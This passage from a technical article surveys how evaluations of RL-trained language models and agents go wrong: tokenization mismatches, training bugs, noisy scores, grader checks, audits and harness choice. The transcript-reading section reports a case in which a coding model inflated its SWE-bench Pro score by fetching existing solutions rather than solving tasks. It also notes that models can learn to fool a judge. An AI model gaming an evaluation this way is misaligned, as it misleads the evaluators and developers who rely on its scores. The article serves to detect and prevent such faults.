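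That timing doesn't show which problem caused the other. Zhang and colleagues got more informative evidence by cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a tenth. The disagreement then stayed small, although the two programs' arithmetic hadn't changed, so rounding alone can't explain why it grew at the higher rate. They hypothesize that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where small numerical differences have bigger effects.

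Their remedy is to start lowering the learning rate after answer length jumps. The jump came around step 100, when average answers grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. The remedy kept training stable for both the 4-billion-weight and 8-billion-weight models. Longer answers could also exceed an evaluation's output limit, so a score that falls after the jump could reflect either truncation or a training failure. If raising the limit restores the score, truncation caused the drop. If the score stays low and the logs show a growing mismatch between the two programs, training is the more likely cause.

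### Training on tokens the model never chose

Agents that use tools are open to a related fault. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes how it typically arises.

1. The model generates a tool call as a sequence of tokens.
2. The training software turns the tokens into text, finds the call and runs the tool.
3. It adds the result to the conversation and converts the whole text back into tokens, either for the next turn or for the update.
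4. The new tokens sometimes differ from the originals. A model may have written "hello" as "he" and "llo", while the conversion produces the single token "hello". Spaces inside a tool call can also change.
5. The update then adjusts the probability of tokens that the model never chose.

The text can look identical even when its tokens have changed, so reading transcripts may not reveal the fault. A Hugging Face article reports that single-turn training looks fine, but that the loss occasionally spikes for no apparent reason once the model uses tools. The article calls the resulting learning signal completely unreliable but gives no measurements, and the damage presumably depends on how often the tokens change. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system, also warns that the resulting disagreement between the programs makes the model worse if it isn't corrected.

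The remedy is to store the sampled tokens instead of rebuilding them from text. *ProRL Agent* (2026) keeps token IDs throughout training and tokenizes only new messages, such as tool results. This requires a chat template that leaves earlier text unchanged when a tool result is added. Hugging Face tested this for 19 model families, and all but Qwen3 passed. Qwen3's template put an empty reasoning block before the latest tool call and removed it once the result arrived. Changing one line of the template fixed the problem.

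Some agents are designed to shorten their history by replacing old turns with a summary. For these agents, Hugging Face advises treating everything up to the last rewrite as a prompt and training only on what follows. This is safe but wasteful, because it may leave only a few hundred usable tokens out of tens of thousands.

Converting tokens to text and back can also cause a mismatch. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains that a harness may send the conversation back as text at every turn, and the server then rebuilds the tokens. If a special formatting marker has leaked into the text, the server encodes it as ordinary characters, and the turn stays malformed for the rest of the attempt. A model that trained on its exact tokens could lose points in such an evaluation even if nothing is wrong with its weights. Rerunning the evaluation with the original tokens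 would show whether the conversion caused the lower score.

Averages can hide faults that start after tool calls. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports runs in which average reward and loss stayed steady while a small share of tokens after tool calls produced increasingly extreme updates. Developers often blame the optimiser when such a run finally fails. Microsoft recommends tracking the most extreme 5% of tokens separately before and after tool calls. It attributes the problem to unfamiliar situations that tools create, and restricting the tools' output reduced it. The experiments were small, and the article doesn't examine whether altered tokens, which would also appear first after tool calls, could explain the problem.

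### Bugs that weakened a rival method

A training bug can distort a comparison between methods even when every model faces the same evaluation. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) investigated methods that mix supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on expert solutions with reinforcement learning. The inventors of these methods had reported better results than the standard sequence, which completes SFT before reinforcement learning begins.

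The researchers found two bugs in widely used software for the supervised stage. When a batch of examples is too large for memory, the software splits it into smaller parts, adds up the corrections from each, and updates the model. A bug in the DeepSpeed library, present since September 2024, discarded every part except the first when developers kept the optimiser in ordinary memory to save space on the graphics processor. Because of the other bug, OpenRLHF averaged the loss within each part and then averaged those averages. If one part has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 2 and another has 900 with a mean loss of 1, the correct mean is 1.1, but OpenRLHF's method gives 1.5.

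Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version. They also trained it with verl, an independent program.

| Software for the supervised stage | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3% |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1% |
| Optimiser repaired | 53.4% |
| Both repaired | 54.0% |
| verl | 53.8% |

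This applies the same one-at-a-time method to training software instead of an evaluation. Fixing the averaging bug alone adds 0.8 points, fixing the optimiser bug alone adds 5.1, and fixing both adds 5.7. The combined gain is 0.2 points less than the sum of the separate gains, but that difference is well within the variation between runs, and so is the 0.8. The stronger evidence for the averaging bug is the loss curve, which became much steadier after the fix. The optimiser bug is beyond doubt, since it also made the measured size of the updates far too small.

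Swapping parts of the evaluation would not have exposed these bugs, because the models really were undertrained and their low scores were accurate. The optimiser bug did not affect the mixed methods, which ran in verl and so didn't use DeepSpeed. It lowered only the scores of the method they were compared with.

After the software was fixed, the standard sequence averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2% for the best mixed method, SRFT. With Llama-3.1-8B, it led by 43.7% to 21.5% on five tests. These margins are less certain than the repairs, because most of the rival scores come from the original papers and some of the Llama models used a different chat template. SRFT still scored higher on tests outside mathematics, by 62.5% to 59.9%. Its own comparison was flawed because of unsuitable training settings, including a low learning rate, rather than the DeepSpeed bug. Limozin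 and colleagues accept that a mixed method might still help if it started from a properly trained model.

### The falling scores at Open-R1

The run that kalomaze blames on overlong filtering shows how hard it is to settle such a question without these tests. The phrase kalomaze quotes, "train/test or difficulty mismatch", comes from lewtun (2025), in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, a log kept by Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face. The entry of 11 April 2025, which credits the idea to another user, describes a run on about 20,000 problems from the Big-Math collection. The reward kept rising, while scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 improved at first and then declined.

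"Mismatch" here meant that the training problems were too easy or too unlike the test problems. In the table at the start, this counts as narrow learning rather than a difference between environments. lewtun tested this explanation by training on new selections of problems. Removing the easier problems improved the evaluation scores and reduced the decline. With a different dataset, made for competition mathematics, reward and evaluation scores rose together.

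These results fit the explanation but don't establish it. Problems that the model always solves add nothing to the update, so removing them leaves more useful problems in each batch. The improvement also fits the project's later view that the batches had been too small. It fits kalomaze's theory less well, because harder problems tend to need longer answers, so the filter should have discarded more of them and done more harm.

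The results with larger batches were also inconclusive. The project reported that increasing the batch size from 32 to 128 problems stopped the collapse, but kalomaze points out that on AIME the run with 128 seemed to be declining again while the one with 64 was not. The test has 30 problems, so that difference could be chance.

A crossed evaluation would have shown whether the evaluation environment was mismatched with the training environment. The project was already testing saved versions of the model during the run, so it could have scored the version with the best MATH-500 result and the final version on both MATH-500 and unused Big-Math problems, in both environments. If the final version had beaten the other on MATH-500 in the training environment, the evaluation would have been at fault. If it had done worse on MATH-500 but better on Big-Math in both environments, the choice of problems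 would have been the likely cause.

The scores should count only correct answers. The project's experiments also rewarded format, so the total reward can rise even when the model gets no more answers right. Ten days earlier, lewtun had found a worse flaw in the reward function, which gave full credit whenever the software couldn't parse the reference answer. That bug was fixed before the run in question.

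A crossed evaluation could not have shown whether filtering or batch size caused a real decline, because both act only during training. Separating their effects would have required pairs of runs that differed only in the filter, at each batch size and with several random seeds.

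## Which routine checks show that a score can be trusted?

Many of the faults described so far were discovered only because a score looked strange. Routine checks can catch some of them earlier, including faults that produce plausible scores.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the reference solution | Broken sandboxes, graders that reject a known right answer | Tests that accept only that one solution | Minutes, no model needed |
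| Grade an empty or trivial answer | Credit for doing nothing | Credit for plausible wrong answers | Minutes, no model needed |
| Reproduce a published score | Wrong settings or templates | Faults that the publisher shared | One evaluation |
| Score both models with one script | Baselines from a different set-up | A script that suits only one of them | One more evaluation |
| Log incomplete attempts | Truncation, failed extraction, tool errors, time-outs | Wrong verdicts on complete attempts | Almost nothing |
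| Compare the judge with people | A judge that is too strict or too lenient | Rare errors, and errors that appear later in training | Hours of reading |
| Run a frozen control | Changes that occur without training | Faults that affect only the trained model | Repeat evaluations |
| Record versions, publish outputs | Changes in software or settings | Anything that nobody goes back to examine | Storage |
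| Read transcripts | Shortcuts and ambiguous tasks | Rare or subtle cases | Hours for each checkpoint |

### Known answers through the grader

The developer can run the first two checks without a model. Each task's reference solution should pass the evaluation, and an empty or trivial answer should fail.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that τ-bench-Airline, a popular benchmark for customer-service agents, failed the second check. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should leave the booking alone, so an agent that returned only empty responses passed these tasks. It scored 38%, while an agent that used GPT-4o scored 35%. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any jobs.

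A fault like the one in τ-bench could easily make an agent appear to have improved after reinforcement learning when it has not. If training makes the agent give up more often, it will pass more of the impossible tasks without understanding the ticket rules any better. Reporting the empty agent's score next to the model's would at least let readers see this risk.

When the reference solution passes, the developer knows that the task is solvable in this sandbox and that the grader accepts at least one right answer, but the grader may still reject others. For example, the original repair would pass the SWE-bench Verified tests that import `get_annotation` because it defines that function, while a correct repair without it would fail. The developer also needs to test the grader on other right answers and on plausible wrong ones. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business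 tasks that change records in a database, requires its grader to reject wrong, missing and extra changes, as well as no change at all.

Developers can test the checks by planting defects in a grader. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) planted seven kinds, one at a time, and its eight automated checks caught every kind on all three targets. But two of the targets share scoring code and the third is synthetic, so the checks may do worse on graders of a different design.

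### A known model and a shared script

The developer can test the rest of the set-up by evaluating a model that already has a published score. A large gap between the published score and the developer's suggests a wrong setting, such as the default that switched off reasoning in the Greek study. A small gap means little, because chance alone can move a score near 50% by about 4 points either way on a 500-problem test. Even a perfect match can't rule out a fault that affects only the trained model, such as a length limit that only its answers exceed.

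In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. For each task, people first check that they can reproduce the published baseline, and the agent then works in a copy of that set-up.

Evaluating the trained and original models with the same script avoids having to borrow a baseline score from another source. Verma describes a trained model that looked broken when first evaluated with thinking mode on, a 512-token limit and a loose answer extractor. He had no comparable score for the original model. He then ran both models with thinking off, a 2,048-token limit and a strict extractor. The trained model scored 90.5% and the original 89.5%. With 200 problems per model, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the 1-point gap doesn't show that training either harmed or improved the model.

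### What to log at every checkpoint

At each checkpoint, the evaluation software should count the attempts that reached the length limit, gave no readable answer, hit a tool error or ran out of time. A sudden change in any of these counts is a reason to distrust the score until someone has read a few of the affected attempts.

Recording which rule extracted each answer also helps. In one of their pilot runs, Xu and colleagues found that 78% of the extracted answers came from a fallback rule that took the last number in the text. When the reasoning stops halfway, that number is right or wrong almost at random. They dropped the rule, even though this made the grader stricter. They argue that constant strictness lowers every checkpoint's score by a similar amount, while random credit makes problems appear to be learned or lost. Their argument holds only if the model keeps boxing its answers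 at the same rate, so they log that rate too.

Training logs can help explain a flat score. Verma records the share of problems on which every attempt earned the same reward. If the reward is flat and this share is high, most problems contribute nothing to the update. If the share is low, the model may still be improving, because the reward in his runs trailed the model's real ability by 50 to 100 steps. He advises measuring this lag on each system before using it to decide when to stop a run.

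### Checking the judge

To validate a judge, the developer compares its verdicts with human grades on a sample of answers. Two error rates, how often the judge rejects right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, are more useful than overall agreement, which can be misleading. If 90% of a model's answers are wrong, a judge that rejects everything agrees with people 90% of the time.

A small sample of human labels gives only a rough estimate of a judge's accuracy. The judge in the GRPO test bed matched 48 of 50 human labels, which is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 87% to 99%. Suppose people label 100 answers from one model and find 50 of them correct, but the judge rejects 10 of those 50. The estimated miss rate is 20%, give or take 11 points. A sample of this size for each model might be just enough to reveal a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 40%, as in the earlier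 invented example, but probably not a smaller one.

The developer should repeat the comparison late in training, because the model may have learned to write answers that fool the judge.

### A model that never trained

Results vary from one evaluation to the next even when every setting is fixed. Repeatedly evaluating a frozen control, a copy of the model that isn't trained during the experiment, shows how large this variation is, because any change in the copy's results must be noise.

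Xu and colleagues evaluated the untrained Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 problems from MATH-500, with greedy decoding and one answer per problem. In the second evaluation, the model failed 9 problems it had solved in the first and solved 6 it had failed. If it had been trained between the two evaluations, someone might have concluded that the training did more harm than good.

Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but its answers can vary because servers process many requests together, and the mix of requests affects the order of the calculations and therefore the rounding. In a test of this explanation on the same 200 problems, 16 verdicts changed between two passes with 64 requests in progress at once, and only 4 changed when requests were sent one at a time. The remaining noise came from a source the researchers couldn't control, perhaps other customers' requests on the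 same server.

They replaced the single answer with 128 randomly sampled attempts per problem. A problem counts as solved if at least 59% of the attempts succeed and as unsolved if fewer than 41% do. Between those thresholds, it keeps its previous status. By this measure, the frozen model lost one problem and gained none. One problem that had counted as lost under greedy decoding had a success rate of 89.8% in both evaluations.

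A second measure was less reliable. To test whether training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, researchers often count the problems that the untrained model failed on every attempt but the trained model solved at least once. By this rule, the frozen model would count as having learned 7 of 25 problems (28%), even though its weights never changed. It had solved each of the seven only once in 128 attempts, by luck. Requiring two successes lowered the false-positive rate to 0 of 25, which seemed to fix the measure.

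But they had measured that zero only once. Every experiment in the study began by evaluating the same untrained model, so they already had 11 such evaluations on AIME and could compare each with the other ten. Over these 110 comparisons, the rule with two successes had a false rate of 5.8%. One trained model's score of 4.8% had looked like a small real effect, but it was no better than noise.

Four evaluations of the untrained model would still have been too few, because the estimated false rate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8% depending on which four were used. Keeping the estimate within 2 percentage points of the figure from all 11 evaluations required nine.

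Xu and colleagues then replaced the cut-off with a significance test. They pooled the 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested whether the trained model's success rate on each problem was significantly higher than the pooled rate. When they treated each untrained evaluation in turn as if it came from a trained model, they found no false improvements. On 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times, distillation improved 8 to 11 in each run, and the self-training methods improved 0 to 2. For the 10 problems that the untrained model had never solved, the difference was not significant.

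The control also showed that most of the losses reported earlier for STaR (106 problems) and the majority vote (88) were real, because a frozen model typically lost only 8 over the same number of checkpoints. A control with only two evaluations had given a figure of 5, because noise has fewer chances to change a problem's status when there are fewer checkpoints.

The study recommends seven practices:

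1. Run a frozen control for every statistic and report its uncertainty.
2. Give the control the same design as the trained model's evaluation, including the number of checkpoints.
3. Estimate success rates from many attempts instead of relying on one.
4. Test each problem against a pooled baseline instead of using a cut-off.
5. Log answer length at every checkpoint.
6. Calculate the necessary sample size in advance.
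7. Train with at least three random seeds and score them all on the same problems.

Running two more seeds changed the conclusion about the majority vote. With the first seed, it raised accuracy by 4.0 points on a set of 175 problems, but with the next two, accuracy fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points. STaR gained between 5.6 and 6.9 points with all three seeds.

The study cost $3,171 on a hosted service, including $340 for the frozen evaluations and $282 for the extra seeds. Three of the seven controls cost nothing because they only required re-analysing existing records. Most of the money went on generating answers, about 600,000 for each method (128 attempts at 1,163 problems over four checkpoints). The same design would cost far more with a larger model or with agents that take hours per task.

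### How many problems does a small gain need?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises a model's true score from 60% to 63%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. If the two models answer different problems, once each, the number of problems per model is about

n = 7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.63 × 0.37) / 0.03² ≈ 4,100

The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. Most of the uncertainty arises because one model might happen to get an easier set of problems. If both models answer the same problems, that source of luck disappears. In every 100 problems, the results might look like this:

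| | Trained model right | Trained model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model right | 57 | 3 |
| Untrained model wrong | 6 | 34 |

The 91 problems on which the models agree tell us nothing about which is better. Only the other 9 matter, and they favour the trained model by 6 to 3. The calculation becomes

n = 7.84 × (0.09 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 780

The paired comparison needs less than a fifth as many problems. It needs more if many answers change by chance, as they did for the frozen model. If the models disagreed on 16% of problems instead of 9%, with the same 3-point gain, the developer would need about 1,390 problems. Averaging several attempts at each problem reduces this noise.

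More elaborate statistical methods may also help. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that one family of these methods often measures the uncertainty of scores more precisely than current techniques. It illustrated them with data from 22 models on three benchmarks.

These calculations compare two particular models. A claim about a training method also has to allow for differences between training runs, which can take much more compute. Verma found a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs that differed only in their seed, and the three Greek runs reported earlier have a similar one, 4.4 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, each method would need about 16 runs to detect a 5-point difference, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. A caption in Verma's book states that three runs are enough for a 5-point gain, but he labels that result only "suggestive" in the table,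 and his formula agrees with the table.

Few developers can afford 44 runs. They can reduce the number needed by using a less variable training recipe, since halving the standard deviation cuts it to a quarter, or they can make a weaker claim. After applying the formula to his earlier findings, Verma withdrew a claim that a compressed 4-bit version of a model trained as well as the 16-bit version, because the claim rested on a single seed.

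### A ranking from 36 questions

Verma chose between checkpoints of his search agent by testing them on about 36 questions from each dataset. A score near 50% on such a test is uncertain by about 16 points either way. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. With 500 questions from each, its scores fell to 55.6% and 35.0%, and the differences between checkpoints that had guided his choice disappeared. Such a fall is to be expected, because the highest score on a small test is often partly due to luck.

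Choosing the measure after seeing the results has a similar effect. When Verma compared several methods for stabilising training, COMBO had the highest validation accuracy at step 40, but GSPO reached the highest training reward within 100 steps. COMBO came fourth on training reward, partly because its run had stopped early. Verma now chooses the measure and the training budget before starting a comparison.

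Larger tests can still give inconsistent scores. Two of Verma's evaluations, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave the same checkpoint average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. The checkpoint ranked first in both, but chance is unlikely to explain the 7.7-point gap, so something in the set-up probably differed. Verma hasn't found the cause and treats the average as unresolved.

### Versions and individual outputs

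Gaps like that are easier to explain if the developer has kept a full record of each run. In another case, Verma found that a number wouldn't reproduce because a software library had changed. His records include the exact versions of the model, serving software and evaluation script. A complete record would also include the prompt, chat template, decoding settings, limits, extractor and answer key.

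Recording the evaluation setup doesn't prevent changes to a service that someone else runs. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scanned financial documents, reports that the list of functions in one of its hosted tools changed during the evaluation.

If developers also publish each answer with its verdict, others can regrade the answers with a different extractor, make paired comparisons, or see which problems the length limit affected. The full records from Xu and colleagues take up about 15 gigabytes, so they released counts for each problem and offer the answers on request. Readers can recompute every figure in the paper from the counts, but they would need the answers to find a grading mistake.

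### Checklists and automated audits

Zhu and colleagues turned many of these checks into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One part covers whether completing a task requires the ability it is meant to test. Another covers whether the grader gives credit exactly when the agent has succeeded, and a third covers reporting. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in the tasks of seven, flaws in the grading of seven, and gaps in the reporting of all ten.

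Some of the flaws had large effects. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 points because it tested them on too narrow a range of inputs. Using the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced overestimation by 33 points.

Newer benchmarks include self-assessments against the checklist. *TreasuryQA Bench* reports a "no" for keeping its set-up frozen and a "partly" for several other items, and *Automating ML for Science* reports that it lacks a comparison with human researchers. These disclosures are useful, but a benchmark's creators may miss the same faults when assessing it that they missed when designing it.

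Automated audits can check far more tasks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

That figure depends on how often the auditor is right. In one test, the auditor found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed. Only 58.3% of its findings matched one of those fixes, though some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed. On two science benchmarks, 40.7% and 50.0% of its findings closely matched a known fault. These tests used an older model than the main audit, so they don't give the main audit's error rate. They do suggest that a person should confirm each finding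 before anyone removes a task.

When Wang and colleagues left out the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. The rise alone doesn't prove that the tasks were faulty, because scores would also rise if the auditor had mistaken difficult tasks for broken ones.

Audits also go out of date. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, notes that tasks that depend on live online services can become easier or harder after an audit. In the paper's pilot runs, auditing alone didn't reliably detect tasks that had changed over time, so the paper added another stage.

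Official guidance is still developing. NIST invited comments on the first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until March 2026. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, does not cover how to interpret results and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents.

### Reading transcripts

A model can also earn a high score by exploiting the test set-up, so evaluators review transcripts for signs of this. NIST considers such a score invalid even if the model broke no explicit rule, because the test no longer measures what the evaluator intended. Such a score also makes comparisons unfair to models that do the task as intended.

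*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a case at Poolside, which develops coding models. During a reinforcement-learning run, a model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, enough to top the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump. The team reviewed samples and found that the model had been obtaining existing solutions instead of writing its own.

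Some developers read transcripts before they add a task to a benchmark. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) runs several agents on each new task, and people and models then review the attempts for unintended shortcuts and for questions with more than one reasonable answer. Reading transcripts early can also prevent a wasted training run. Brown and Brand, in the talk summarized on hamel.dev, recommend reading transcripts and fixing the evaluation before trying to improve a score through training.

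The main difficulty is the number of transcripts. If a problem affects 2% of attempts, someone who reads 50 transcripts at random has a 36% chance of missing it, and someone who reads 150 still has about a 5% chance. Adams and colleagues use language models to search for known kinds of exploit, but these searches can miss new kinds, so people at Poolside still read samples. After training, the most informative transcripts to read first are those for tasks the model has only just begun to solve.

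## Should training and evaluation environments match?

Many of the faults described so far would disappear if developers always evaluated a model in its training environment. But some developers change the environment on purpose to see how the model performs in unfamiliar conditions.

The argument for matching is that a score shouldn't depend on details nobody meant to test. If a developer wants to know whether an agent can repair programs, a 2,000-character limit on test logs or the name of a tool shouldn't affect the result. A matched evaluation on new problems is also the most direct way to find out whether training worked, because an unfamiliar environment may hide what the model learned.

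The argument for using different environments is that users write their own prompts and connect their own tools, so a gain that exists only in the training environment helps them little. Coding agents' gains vary from one harness to another. An evaluation that uses the training grader also repeats its errors. The checker that accepted "{" as a correct answer would have given an excellent score to the model that exploited it. In *DR Tulu*, the run with the highest training reward did much worse in evaluations with other judges.

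These arguments mostly concern different parts of the environment. Few people would defend an accidental length limit or a faulty grader that nobody checks. It is harder to decide whether the problems and prompts should match, and two studies test this.

### Practising on the test itself

A matched benchmark usually takes its training and test problems from the same source. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much such a test reveals. They trained one copy of a model with GRPO on a benchmark's training problems and another, the "oracle", on the test problems themselves. They then scored both on the test problems and calculated the Oracle Performance Gap:

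gap = (oracle's score − ordinary model's score) / oracle's score

The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DeepScaler is a collection of competition mathematics, and HeadQA contains questions from Spanish medical exams.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on a tenth of the training problems | Trained on all of them | Oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
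| GSM8K | 88.4% | 88.8% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.1% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

Training on the test problems gave almost no advantage. The advantage also stayed below 2% with another training algorithm, with a Llama model and on three further reasoning benchmarks. Chen and colleagues infer that the training and test problems are so similar that doing well on unseen problems is no longer good evidence of generalisation, and that these benchmarks can't measure further progress.

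The data don't fully support that inference, because a model that had learned real mathematics from the training problems would also match the oracle. The oracle is a weak upper limit, since it still failed 26% of the MATH problems it had practised on. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, so it can't memorise the answers to problems that are too hard for it.

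Supervised training did produce large gaps. On MATH, the 7B model scored 64.2% after supervised training on the test problems and 42.0% after training on worked solutions to the training problems. But both scores are below the model's 68.8% before this training, so the training damaged the model and makes a poor comparison. The large gain on HeadQA is also doubtful. The paper's HeadQA baselines for both model sizes match, to two decimal places, the scores it reports elsewhere for models with supervised training on the test set, which may be a copying error.

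The paper's further tests are more useful for deciding whether training and evaluation should match. In one, Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 problems with similar content and tested them on five sets of 80 problems, ranging from very similar to the training problems to very different. The 7B model gained 7.25 points on the most similar set and lost 2.5 on the least similar. A 3B model gained 2.25 points and lost 3.75. Losses this small on 80 problems could be chance, but both models' gains shrank with each less similar set. A developer who tested only on the most similar problems would have missed this decline.

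Another test sorted MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each. On new hard problems, the 7B model trained on the hardest level scored only 2.5 points higher than the one trained on the easiest. Its lead was larger, 64.0% to 52.0%, on hard problems from its own training set, although the two models' averages over all levels were only 1.5 points apart. The effect was clearer for the 3B model, which scored 47.5% on new hard problems when trained on the hardest level and 32.5% when trained on the easiest.

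The last test used problems with altered rules. In one, speed was defined as time divided by distance, so the speed of a car that travels 120 km in 2 hours was 1/60, but the model answered 60. The trained 7B model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on altered ones. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that models recite what they have memorised. They give no score for the untrained model on the altered problems, so the result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning caused the weakness, worsened it or reduced it.

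### One model, five prompts

All these tests vary the problems, but Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, kept the questions fixed and varied the prompt. Their benchmark tests whether models recognise mock politeness, using scenes from the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. In one scene, a consort warmly congratulates a newly pregnant rival. Everyone present knows that the emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the congratulation hints that the child isn't his.

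Qwen3-8B was trained with a mixture of supervised learning and GRPO. The training prompt told the model to write out the evidence, any mismatch between wording and emotion, what each listener understood, and the speaker's intent before it answered. The standard prompt asked for an answer without these steps. The table compares these two prompts and three others on the same 216 multiple-choice questions from episodes the model hadn't seen in training.

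| Prompt | Untrained model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompt | 38.6% | 74.5% | +35.9 |
| Standard prompt, with the full scene | 40.7% | 59.3% | +18.6 |
| Dialogue only | 44.0% | 52.8% | +8.8 |
| Standard, plus a definition of mock politeness | 29.2% | 43.5% | +14.3 |
| Standard, plus an expert's comments on the line | 60.6% | 75.5% | +14.9 |

Which score is more useful depends on how the model will be prompted. The 74.5% measures how well the model does when prompted as it was in training, and the 35.9-point gain shows that training worked under those conditions. A company that controls the prompt in its own product could reasonably use the 74.5%. The 59.3% is a better guide for users who supply the scene and simply ask what the speaker meant.

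The first two rows give all four scores of a crossed evaluation. The distortion is 17.3 points (35.9 − 18.6), nearly half of the matched gain. Almost all of it comes from the trained model, which loses 15.2 points without the training prompt. The steps alone didn't help the untrained model, and at most 5.6% of its answers were unreadable, so its low score was not mainly a formatting problem. Training seems to have taught the model to use the steps, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect comes from reasoning in steps and how much from a habit tied to the prompt's wording.

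Training helped under every prompt, so its benefit isn't just an effect of the training prompt, but the size of the gain varies fourfold across prompts. These figures are approximate. The 38.6% is an average over 62 evaluations, but each trained score comes from a single evaluation, and a second training run reached 71.8% instead of 74.5%.

Kang and colleagues also report 67.0% on their public leaderboard, up from 36.8% before training. This figure is useful for comparing the model with others on the leaderboard, but it shouldn't be treated as a third measure of the prompt's effect alongside 59.3% and 74.5%, because it comes from 585 different questions and takes a majority vote over three orderings of the options.

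In a more demanding change to the evaluation, the model had to describe each listener's reaction in its own words. A judge that played no part in training scored these descriptions at 26.9% before training and 27.4% after, and a second judge scored them at 31.0% both times. On multiple-choice questions about what a listener privately concludes, which matched the training format, the score nearly doubled, from 34.2% to 67.5%. Those questions alone would not have shown that the improvement was limited to multiple choice. On six outside tests of sarcasm and implied meaning, the trained model gained between 0.6 and 6.0 points.

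An unfamiliar template can also break a model's output. When Kang and colleagues used a thinking template that had not appeared in training, the models trained with reinforcement learning repeated text from the prompt, so a score from that run would be a poor measure of mock politeness.

Training on a single prompt doesn't always make a model this sensitive. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to produce random numbers that follow a stated distribution, using one prompt template. The evaluation prompts added an irrelevant sentence about the weather, rephrased the request, or put the same details into JSON, a structured data format. Each fine-tuned model did better with its worst prompt than the original model did with its best. These changes were mild, and the models still only had to return a number, so the result may not extend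 to agents or long reasoning.

### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

The same disagreement arose over how to test commercial models on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of interactive puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. It supplies all the information needed to solve each puzzle, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and summarises older parts of a long conversation (compaction).

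The two best scores come from different reasoning settings, so a fairer comparison holds the setting fixed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be chance. The differences between the columns are far too large to be chance.

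ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like figure because every provider's model faces the same interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the puzzles under these conditions. The benchmark's designers originally wanted to exclude human ingenuity built into a harness rather than the model. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the hand-crafted harness that greatly helped Claude Opus 4.6 on a known puzzle environment left it at 0% on an unfamiliar one, which supports their concern.

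The Provider Adapter is less open to this objection, because its features weren't made for the puzzles. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said he would bar harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allow general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he accepts if the companies report the settings and the cost.

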